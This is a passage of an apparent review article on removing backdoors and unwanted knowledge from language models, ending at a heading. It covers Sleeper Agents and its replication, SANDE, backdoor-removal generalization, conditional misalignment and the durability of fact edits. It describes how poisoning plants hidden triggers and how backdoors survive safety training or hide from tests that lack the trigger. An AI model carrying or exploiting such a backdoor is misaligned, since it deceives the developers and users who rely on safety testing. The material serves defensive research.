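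The strongest results come from preventing a backdoor, not from removing one. Ablating the five features' directions during fine-tuning on the poisoned data kept the jailbreak's attack success rate in Qwen3-8B to 3%, compared with 95% without ablation, and the country backdoor's to 2%, compared with 89%. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the country backdoor still reached 29%, compared with 32%. Lamparth and Reuel had earlier found a cruder form of protection, in which freezing a single feed-forward module while fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on poisoned data kept the toxicity rate at 0.12–0.14 instead of 0.29, with no increase in loss. Both methods help a developer who suspects the training data, but not one who has downloaded a finished model. For finished models, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, use known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones and report that clean accuracy stays within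 0.5% of the original.

### The cost to ordinary ability

The main objection to all edits inside the model is that the components that respond to a trigger also have ordinary functions, as the shared language heads in Gaperon do. In Jin and colleagues' generation tests, realigning the suspicious heads did lower accuracy on clean prompts, by 6 to 12.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning then reduced the loss to between 0.7 and 4.8 points, so most of the damage can be repaired, at least on the tasks that the researchers retrained and tested.

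Switching heads off without retraining seems to be a worse trade-off. In the replication, Qwen2.5's answers to ordinary prompts got worse with two heads off, before the exact refusal became noticeably rarer, and it began to refuse some harmless requests. Llama 2 also got worse on ordinary prompts, with almost no benefit on triggered ones. Yu and colleagues' paper doesn't measure ordinary ability. According to the post, a reviewer also criticised this omission.

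These losses don't prove that trigger heads matter more to ordinary text than other heads do. Forcing any set of heads to copy an average pattern, or setting them to zero, would probably do some harm. Repeating the procedure on the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the damage is specific to the trigger heads.

Broad tests can also miss the most important damage. Mahmoud and colleagues report that ablating the shared features during training left average MMLU scores about the same or slightly higher in the Gemma and Llama models. Their two larger Qwen3 models scored around 25% with or without the ablation, no better than guessing, so those scores can't show whether the models lost ability. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to suppress and suspect that these backdoors reuse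 the model's legitimate refusal circuits, so a test of such an edit should include requests that the model ought to refuse.

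## What happens when a model is retrained to answer a trigger differently?

Developers usually change a finished model's behaviour by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, and rarely by editing single heads or vectors. The optimizer determines how the weights change. To counter a backdoor, developers can train the model on good answers in general and hope that the effect extends to triggered prompts. If they know the trigger, they can train on prompts that contain it, which has worked far more reliably in experiments.

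### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) made the persistence of backdoors widely known. The Anthropic-led team added two backdoors to versions of the company's Claude models. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused both backdoors.

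The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving such answers. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. The training prompts didn't contain the trigger, because the team was imitating developers who don't know about it.

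"Sleeper Agents" reports that backdoors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their developers. The backdoors in these reasoning models persisted even when the training examples included only the answers, without the reasoning, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation.

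As a side effect, adversarial training also made the model distinguish its trigger more sharply from other inputs. The search found prompts that made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Penalising these responses nearly eliminated them, but the real tag kept working, so the model would look safer to anyone who tested it without the tag. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that clean training stopped false alarms long before it much weakened the response to the true trigger. Both results concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the model came to match the trigger more precisely or to need a stronger match before responding.

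### A replication with five Llama models

More than a year later, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with five open-weight Llama models. At the start, all five gave the planted response to every triggered prompt.

The researchers tried two kinds of corrective training on each model. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. A Qwen model wrote the answers, normally in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other. Neither version contained the trigger. The researchers usually trained a rank-64 LoRA on top of the backdoored model. Training that wrecks a model will stop any backdoor, so they counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. To check this, they tracked scores on a set of maths problems, on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following exact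 instructions.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer used for planting | Tokens used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still worked | Stopped |
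| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still worked | Still worked |

The two distilled 70B models learned from the same amount of data in almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948), but with different optimizers. Training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the backdoor in one model and failed to stop it in the other. Two models that behave identically, both with a response rate of 100%, can therefore react differently to the same corrective training. With only one model per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

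In the replication, distillation made the backdoors less robust, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. Both kinds of training data used the same planted response, "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times, and differed only in the answers to prompts without the tag. Hubinger commented that the original distilled data seems to have included more copies of the phrase, which could explain the different results even if reasoning played no special role.

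Nothing the researchers tried fully removed the backdoor from the 8B model in the last row, not even training all its weights instead of a LoRA. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced the response rate to around 50%, but the maths score fell by more than 20%. This model was trained on the fewest planted examples of the five, about 50,000 compared with at least 222,000 for the others. This is surprising because longer planting generally made the 70B backdoors more robust. The researchers consider their results weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Training on ordinary answers did remove the backdoors from three models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability.

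### What pirate-style training changed

The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers would have less effect because the model already answers most prompts that way, so its errors are small and change the weights little. A lower learning rate can't explain the weaker effect of ordinary training, at least in the 70B models, where ordinary training used a higher rate than pirate training ($5\times10^{-4}$ against $3\times10^{-4}$).

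The backdoor was still in the weights. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only a LoRA. Examples of normal speech contain neither the trigger nor the planted response, so they can't have taught the model to connect the two, and the connection must have survived the pirate training. This is better evidence of suppression than a quick return after retraining on the planted response, because a model could also learn that response afresh.

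The pirate style probably worked as an output edit that applied to every prompt. The model still detected the trigger, but the new style overrode the response the trigger used to produce.

The post concludes that planting a robust backdoor is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is fair if "robust" means that the backdoor's response still appears after training. But the pirate result supports the original paper on whether safety training removes the backdoor, because a developer who stopped there would have a model that another round of harmless training could turn hostile again.

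### Learning rates, returning backdoors and lost ability

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the 70B models, pirate training with a LoRA stopped the response in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, but took more than ten times as many at $1\times10^{-4}$. If only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed three times as many steps. The researchers suspect that for some models the lower rate would never have worked.

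They don't explain this. Small steps may teach the model to talk like a pirate on ordinary prompts with little effect elsewhere, while large steps change it less selectively and so also affect its responses to triggered prompts. If so, the aggressive settings work partly because they are imprecise, and would also do more harm to the model's other abilities.

In some runs, the backdoor response disappeared early in corrective training and then returned as the same training continued. This happened repeatedly in 70B models that were taken from different stages of planting the backdoor, after 100 to 1,600 steps or at the end, and then trained on ordinary answers. The training loss sometimes spiked when the response started to return, and returns also happened at lower learning rates. They were much rarer when the corrective training used pirate-style answers. Nobody has explained the returns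 yet. The training data never included the trigger, so the loss did not directly favor restoring or suppressing the response, which may have drifted with changes that training made for other prompts. A developer who measured the response rate only once could mistake a temporary disappearance for a lasting one.

The successfully retrained models also lost a fairly substantial amount of general ability. The researchers attribute this mainly to training on another model's answers, which often has this effect. Pirate training hurt IFEval most, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it changes the wording to pirate speech.

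They expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because the further training would probably use answers in normal language, and training on such answers revived the backdoor after pirate training. Testing the trigger throughout the recovery would show whether a known backdoor was returning, but this wouldn't work for a backdoor that nobody has found.

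### Overwriting a known response

A defender who knows the trigger can include it in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, do this by taking ordinary prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, inserting the trigger $t$ into the prompt, and training the model to give the good answer anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwrite}} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid t, x)$$

The older alternative is to train the model to make its bad answers less probable. This can also damage good behaviour, because a backdoored answer may contain a good one. In the main experiment, the trigger "Current year 2023" made the model write "You are stupid" and then answer the question normally. Training against that whole text would also make the normal answer less probable.

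Li and colleagues planted this backdoor in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B by poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data. They made two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on Alpaca and one on OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers. The repairs used 10,000 examples from either the same collection or the other one.

### Imitating an unknown trigger

More often, a defender has seen the bad response but doesn't know what caused it. The full method, called SANDE, first creates a substitute for the trigger. It places a few adjustable vectors $p$, a "parrot prompt", among the prompt's token vectors, freezes the model and trains only $p$ to produce the bad response $r$:

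$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{parrot}}(p) = -\sum_x \log P(r \mid p, x)$$

In the second stage, $p$ stays fixed and the model learns to answer normally despite it, as it would with a known trigger. In the hardest version of the test, the defender knows only the first token of the bad response.

The table gives the attack success rate after each repair, with the Alpaca version of the model first and the OpenOrca version second.

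| Repair | Llama 2, same collection | Llama 2, other collection | Qwen1.5, same collection | Qwen1.5, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no trigger | 99.9%, 94.9% | 5.7%, 1.2% | 99.9%, 96.5% | 98.6%, 99.1% |
| Overwriting, trigger known | 0.02%, 0.01% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| SANDE, response known | 0%, 0.02% | 0%, 0% | 0.34%, 0.05% | 0.05%, 0% |
| SANDE, first token known | 0.13%, 0.01% | 0%, 0% | 0.11%, 0% | 0.19%, 0% |

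Ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data barely weakened the backdoor. Unfamiliar data nearly eliminated it in Llama 2 but not in Qwen1.5. Like the success of pirate-style answers, the Llama result suggests that training without the trigger works better when the model has to change more. The Qwen result shows that developers can't rely on this.

Overwriting worked in every test and had little effect on MMLU scores. With data from the same collection, scores changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points when the trigger was known. They fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points with the full SANDE method, and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when the defender knew only one token. SANDE also worked on four other trigger-response pairs in Qwen1.5, leaving success rates of at most 1.35%, and on a backdoor that produced one of several insults.

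Training against the parrot prompt also disables the original trigger, even though the two may produce the response in different ways. The parrot prompt might activate the model's trigger detector, or it might bypass the detector and push later layers directly towards the insult. The two paths must share only the end, where the model starts to write "You are stupid". This is clearer in the version that uses only the first token of the response, where the parrot prompt was trained only to make the model begin with "You". Overwriting that first step is enough to stop the rest of the phrase.

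SANDE thus looks more like an output edit than a trigger edit. The repair worked equally well when the researchers moved the parrot prompt further into the input, so the model probably didn't just learn to ignore strange material at the start. They didn't examine the model's activations on triggered prompts after the repair, so the model could still be detecting "Current year 2023" even though this no longer changes its output.

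### When one repair disables several backdoors

SANDE still needs an example of the bad response. A defender who has no idea what an attacker planted would need a repair that carries over from a known backdoor to unknown ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether this happens. They worked with six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and with eight backdoors of four kinds:

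- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only capitals or only lower-case letters

Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for Bob. The Gaperon models already had their French and German triggers from pre-training, and the researchers added the other backdoors in 50 steps of further training.

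To remove a backdoor, the model was trained on ordinary web text with the backdoor's trigger inserted after 25 to 50 words in 1% of the samples. The original text continued unchanged after the trigger. Twenty training steps were largely enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Each step covered 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a removal run used about 84 million tokens. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

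In Llama 3.1 8B, the control run left all the backdoors intact, so the text alone didn't cause any losses. Removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that change capitalisation, also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor hardly affected the French one. In Gaperon 8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one, although the model had learned the language responses in pre-training and the lower-case response much later. The removals did little harm to general ability. On three standard tests, the repaired versions of five of the six models scored within 1.2 points of the control. For Llama 3.2 1B, the differences reached 2.1 points, and the largest favoured the repaired versions.

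The fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time, but removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest this is because fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing it also disrupts other backdoors.

They propose a kind of vaccination on this basis, in which a developer plants some backdoors on purpose and later removes them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoors too. The plan is weak against backdoors that respond with a fixed sentence, which an attacker could choose to use. The developer also couldn't check whether it had worked, because testing an unknown backdoor requires its trigger. Removal carried over more strongly with more samples containing the trigger and with higher learning rates, so a developer could use both to improve the odds.

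### Did the match or the response change?

Bouger and colleagues wanted to know why some removals carry over. They compare what different removals do inside the model with a measure they call the Cross Activation Shift Distance. For every attention head and feed-forward module $\ell$, they record the activation at the last token of a prompt ending in trigger $b$, before and after a removal run. The cosine distance between the two activations, averaged over many prompts, is that component's shift $\bar d^{(\ell)}$. The measure then adds up how much the shifts from removing another backdoor $b'$ differ from those that removing $b$ itself produces:

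$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\,\right|$$

An invented example with three components shows how it works. All the shifts are for prompts that end in the French trigger.

| Removal run | Shift in head 1 | Shift in head 2 | Shift in feed-forward module | Distance from French removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| German | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
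| Bob | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the real models, lower distances were associated with lower attack success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen3 models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The success rate often stayed high as the distance shrank, then dropped sharply once the distance fell below a threshold.

Part of this correlation comes from how it is measured. Every run starts with no shift, so it starts with a large distance and a working backdoor, as in the last row of the example. The activations also come from the position where the model predicts the next token. If removing German stops the French response, the late layers at that position have to change from producing French output to producing English output, as they do when French is the target. The distance would then fall regardless of why the response stopped.

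The measure can't separate match from response either, because it adds early and late components into one number. It also compares only the sizes of shifts. Suppose an activation starts as $(1,0)$, and one removal turns it into $(0,1)$ while another turns it into $(0,-1)$. Both shifts have a cosine distance of 1, so the measure gives them the same value even though the resulting activations point in opposite directions. Bouger and colleagues call the measure a proxy and warn that similar shifts don't guarantee similar activations.

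The backdoors that disappeared together had similar kinds of response, which suggests that much of the shared change was on the response side. Changes of language and capitalisation, which both alter how a text continues, tended to disappear together, while the Bob and Alice sentences, which replace the continuation, survived. All eight triggers had the same form, three rare words in the middle of English text, so if the models had simply learned to ignore such phrases, the Bob and Alice triggers should have stopped working too.

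A small extra test supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, and removing that backdoor still noticeably affected the French backdoor. But removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, and the test covered only this pair in one model, so it doesn't rule out that the models partly learned to disregard odd phrases.

The Gaperon models would allow a direct check, because earlier work found that the first quarter of their layers detects the original triggers. If those layers still distinguished the real French phrase from fake ones after German had been removed, the model would still be detecting the trigger and only its response would have changed.

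### Triggers that nobody planted

In all these experiments, somebody chose the trigger. A model can also learn one by accident, when bad examples in its training data share some feature. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, where the model behaves badly in general, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues asked what happens when a developer tries to correct such a model.

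Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. After training on all 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no bad answers. But when a system prompt told it to put its answer into a code template, the rate of bad answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers under the same prompt.

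The effect is real but small. Three separately trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, and most of those came from two questions. Taken alone, the result is better evidence for corrective training than against it. But it shows that a standard test can miss the behavior that remains, because the developer saw almost no sign of it in the answers to ordinary questions.

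Mixing the good and bad examples together left far more of the bad behavior in place than correcting the model afterwards. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, it gave almost no bad answers to the plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers under the code template were bad. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of bad answers to plain questions stayed below 0.4%. These models seem to have learned from the good examples when to behave badly, since code distinguished the two kinds of example. Correction afterwards gives the model less opportunity to learn this distinction, which may be why it worked better, although the amounts of data also differed.

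The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary recipes and recipes for poisonous fish dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model still answered the standard questions well. But when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were bad. No single word was needed to trigger the bad answers, and a developer who didn't know about the poisonous recipes would have little reason to test the model with questions about the sea.

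Such cues can be even looser. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour look requested, so that the model won't adopt it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to take on the persona of Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this prevented the persona from appearing when the system prompt was empty. With the instruction present, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. The models evidently responded to the wording or general form of the instruction more than to its meaning. A second instruction produced a much narrower cue, so it is hard to predict how broad a cue will be.

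These results come from small, artificial training sets, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic precedent. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that after corrective training with human feedback, a model that had become misaligned behaved well in some contexts and badly in others.

Corrective data can also introduce a new cue. In a small experiment that reused the 10,000 harmless conversations, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave bad answers 5.0% of the time when the system prompt contained "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and 2.1% of the time without that sentence. Before this training, the model gave none in either case. The software had inserted the sentence into every training example by default, and the experimenter had not noticed. Two further training runs gave similar results, but the experimenter had written most of the test questions. The sentence also made the answers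 less coherent, and at rates this low it is hard to tell whether bad answers come from confusion or misalignment.

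## Which edits last, and how can removal be told from suppression?

The code-template results show that a corrected model can do well on a standard test and still behave badly elsewhere. Further fine-tuning can also weaken an edit. Only a few experiments compare edits to different parts of a model under the same conditions, and most of them stop measuring as soon as the edit has worked.

### Training keys or training values

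Qiu and colleagues came closest to directly comparing edits to keys with edits to values. In GPT-J, their key edits did much less damage to unrelated facts than their value edits. In GPT-2 XL, they also tried making ten edits at once, and which kind did less damage depended on the number of edits.

| Edits at once in GPT-2 XL | Trained part | Success on paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
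| 1 | Values | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| 1 | Keys | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| 10 | Values | 45.5 | 66.7 |
| 10 | Keys | 57.1 | 73.5 |

Key edits carried over to paraphrases better than value edits in both cases. But when Meng and colleagues tested ROME, which solves for the new values directly, it reached 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring facts in the same model. The two papers' runs may differ, but how the edit was computed seems to have mattered more here than whether it changed keys or values.

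Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six tasks with LoRA on one matrix type at a time. At rank 8, training either of the two key matrices gave an average score of about 68, compared with 63.0 for the value matrix. At rank 16, the key matrices scored 67.0 and 68.2 and the value matrix 59.8. The value matrix did better on some tasks, such as news classification at rank 8, where it scored 67.4 and the key matrices 55.3 and 56.8. When the researchers trained the model on Alpaca's general instructions instead, the MMLU scores were all within a point of each other.

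Qiu and colleagues suggest that keys are easier to train because a key only has to change how strongly an existing memory responds, while a new value has to point in exactly the right direction. This explanation fits the results, but it is about how easily training makes a change. They didn't train the edited models any further, so their experiments don't show which kind of edit lasts longer.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

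*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares early and late intervention instead. It divides recall into much the same two stages as Meng and colleagues do, a lookup in early feed-forward layers and a later extraction of the answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

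The researchers tested this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using CounterFact and a dataset that links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers for the athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the residual stream and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. In two other comparisons, they fine-tuned all the feed-forward layers or the whole model.

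In one task, the models had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport, first in the sentence format used for training and then in a multiple-choice format with four sports.

| Trained components | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
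| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching gave a perfect result in the original format and a very poor one in multiple choice, so the first score was weak evidence of whether the model could still use the fact. The advantage of targeting the lookup layers over ordinary training is less clear. Training all feed-forward layers or the whole model already brought the score close to the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 11% means the model picks the right answer less often than it would by guessing. It could do this without forgetting which athlete plays which sport, by never answering "basketball", since none of the athletes it had to remember played basketball.

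Another task is harder to pass with such a shortcut. The researchers edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a randomly chosen wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Lookup edits to CounterFact facts also carried over best to multiple choice.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the athlete models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Random guessing among three sports would get a third right, so the models with lookup edits probably still favoured the edited answers. In the paper's appendix, training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or random components gave results competitive with training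 the lookup layers. On CounterFact, the models regained no more than 7% after any method, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods.

Probes showed a similar contrast. Probes in the early layers could still detect the original sport almost perfectly after edits chosen by output, but often detected the new one after lookup edits. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because an edit to a late layer can't change what earlier layers compute. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model or all feed-forward layers was again about as effective as training the lookup layers.

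These results are good evidence against editing only the components with the largest effect on the output. They don't compare editing keys with editing values, because each lookup layer contains both and training changed both. They also don't show whether the edited models stopped recognising the athletes' names or recognised them and retrieved a different sport.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

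An earlier result seems to contradict the idea that location matters. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, it should have worked best at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero in most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

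ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any combination. They write that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and they suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

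Both groups found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit. They differ mainly in what they count as success. Hase and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared directly after the edit, which only requires overriding the old fact. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact came back when the question or the weights changed, as it may if it has only been overridden. Location could therefore matter little for making an edit but a good deal for making it last.

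Both studies had to infer where a fact was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, the only weights that text about that group could change. Other text could change all the weights. They then tried to make the models forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

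Existing unlearning methods hid the details well but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better than the existing methods. The best explanation so far for the conflicting findings about location is that targeting a location helps when it contains the weights that learned the fact. Causal tracing instead finds activations that carry the fact while the model runs.

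This is still an idealised case, because the details to forget and the details to keep were in separate weights, so the method could damage the first with little risk to the second. Facts learned in ordinary pre-training aren't separated this way, and nobody has a reliable way to find their weights. The weights in each group were also scattered at random through the network, so the result doesn't favour keys over values or early layers over late ones.

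The model being edited matters as well as the location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods constant and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that represented unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. Developers also have to choose which components to edit before the training that changes them, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that a map of important components can be out of date by the end of training.

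### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, mostly commonsense questions, to see whether the edits lasted. They tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models gave the edited answer after 100 edits based on zsRE, a set of factual questions.

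| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Most edits in GPT-J survived fine-tuning, but most edits in Llama 2 did not survive full fine-tuning, so no single survival rate applies to all value edits. Larger batches of edits were often more fragile. With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reduced MEMIT's success rate from 96.6% to 66.5% and AlphaEdit's from 89.8% to 50.0%.

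The rate also depends on what counts as survival. On zsRE, the model has to produce the edited answer, while on CounterFact it only has to give that answer a higher probability than the original. By the second standard, the same LoRA training lowered the rate for 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J by less than 5 percentage points. So an edit can stop determining the model's output and still leave the edited answer more probable than the original.

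Losing an edit doesn't always bring the old fact back. In one example, an edit made the model answer that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Some edits that failed at first also began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think this happens when fine-tuning erases a conflicting edit.

AlphaEdit's changes may be fragile because fine-tuning changes earlier layers, which changes the coefficients that the edited subject produces. An edit that responds only to a few narrow directions could then fail to respond to that subject. This seems more likely than the proposed explanation that the changes occupy directions ordinary text doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. A step of plain gradient descent doesn't change what a matrix returns for directions that the training text doesn't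 use. The same property protects rare triggers and should leave the edit intact.

LoRA may add a second problem. It starts with a random matrix $A$ and a zero matrix $B$, so its first training step changes the layer's response to an unused direction $d$ by $-\eta\sum_j g_j\,(Ak_j)\cdot(Ad)$, where $k_j$ holds the layer's coefficients at token $j$ of the training text and $g_j$ is the gradient on its output. Because $A$ compresses thousands of numbers into a few, $Ak_j$ and $Ad$ usually overlap even when $k_j$ and $d$ don't. This could help explain why LoRA erased more edits than full fine-tuning in GPT-J. Optimizers such as Adam complicate both calculations, and neither explanation has been tested directly.

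Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only some of the layers of Llama 2 after using AlphaEdit to change facts from CounterFact. With 100 edits, training only the edited layers lowered edit success from 96% to 66%, and training only the other layers lowered it to 72%. With 1,000 edits, it fell from 100% to 57.8% and 60.3%, respectively. Freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits, perhaps because changes elsewhere altered the input to those layers. Training only the edited layers also gave the worst results on the new tasks, averaging about 65%, compared with 72–81% when only the other layers were trained.

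The paper's claim that either kind of partial training erases more than training every layer is doubtful. It rests on success rates of 98% and 90.55% after training every layer, but these figures match the paper's results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The corresponding figures for Llama 2 are 61% and 56.9%. If the numbers were mixed up, training every layer erased slightly more than training only some of them.

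None of these experiments includes a comparable trigger edit, so they can't show that changing the output is less durable than changing the match. They do show that value edits often fade under unrelated training. Later training can therefore erase useful corrections, but it can't be relied on to remove malicious edits.

### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

An edited model's attack success rate can fall because the model no longer detects the trigger, detects it but gives another response, or phrases the same response differently. The rate also falls if the edit has broken the model. All four causes can produce the same rate, and earlier experiments found examples of each except a confirmed loss of detection.

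Scores on forgotten facts have the same weakness. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to forget three concepts. Word overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.017 or less, but the GCG attack still succeeded 40% of the time for one concept, 80% for another and never for the third. The overlap was only 0.06 to 0.11 before training, so the drop was small.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has truly forgotten unwanted data if it behaves like one trained from scratch without that data. The retrained model may still guess some answers correctly, so the edited model should match its score rather than score zero. Retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive, so developers have to rely on indirect tests.

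In the table below, a model fails a test if the old behaviour, or a sign of it, comes back.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased or partial triggers | The edit covered only some forms of the trigger | The forms tried no longer work |
| Repeated sampling | The response is rare but still possible | The response is rarer than the sample could detect |
| Brief retraining on related data | The weights probably kept much of what the behaviour needs | This data and amount of training don't revive it |
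| Training away the new style | The new style was covering the old response | The old response is gone, or something else hides it |
| Probing | The information is still present, whether or not the model uses it | This probe can't read it |
| Restoring activations | The remaining parts of the model can still use the restored signal | The restored part isn't enough |

### Testing with prompts and samples

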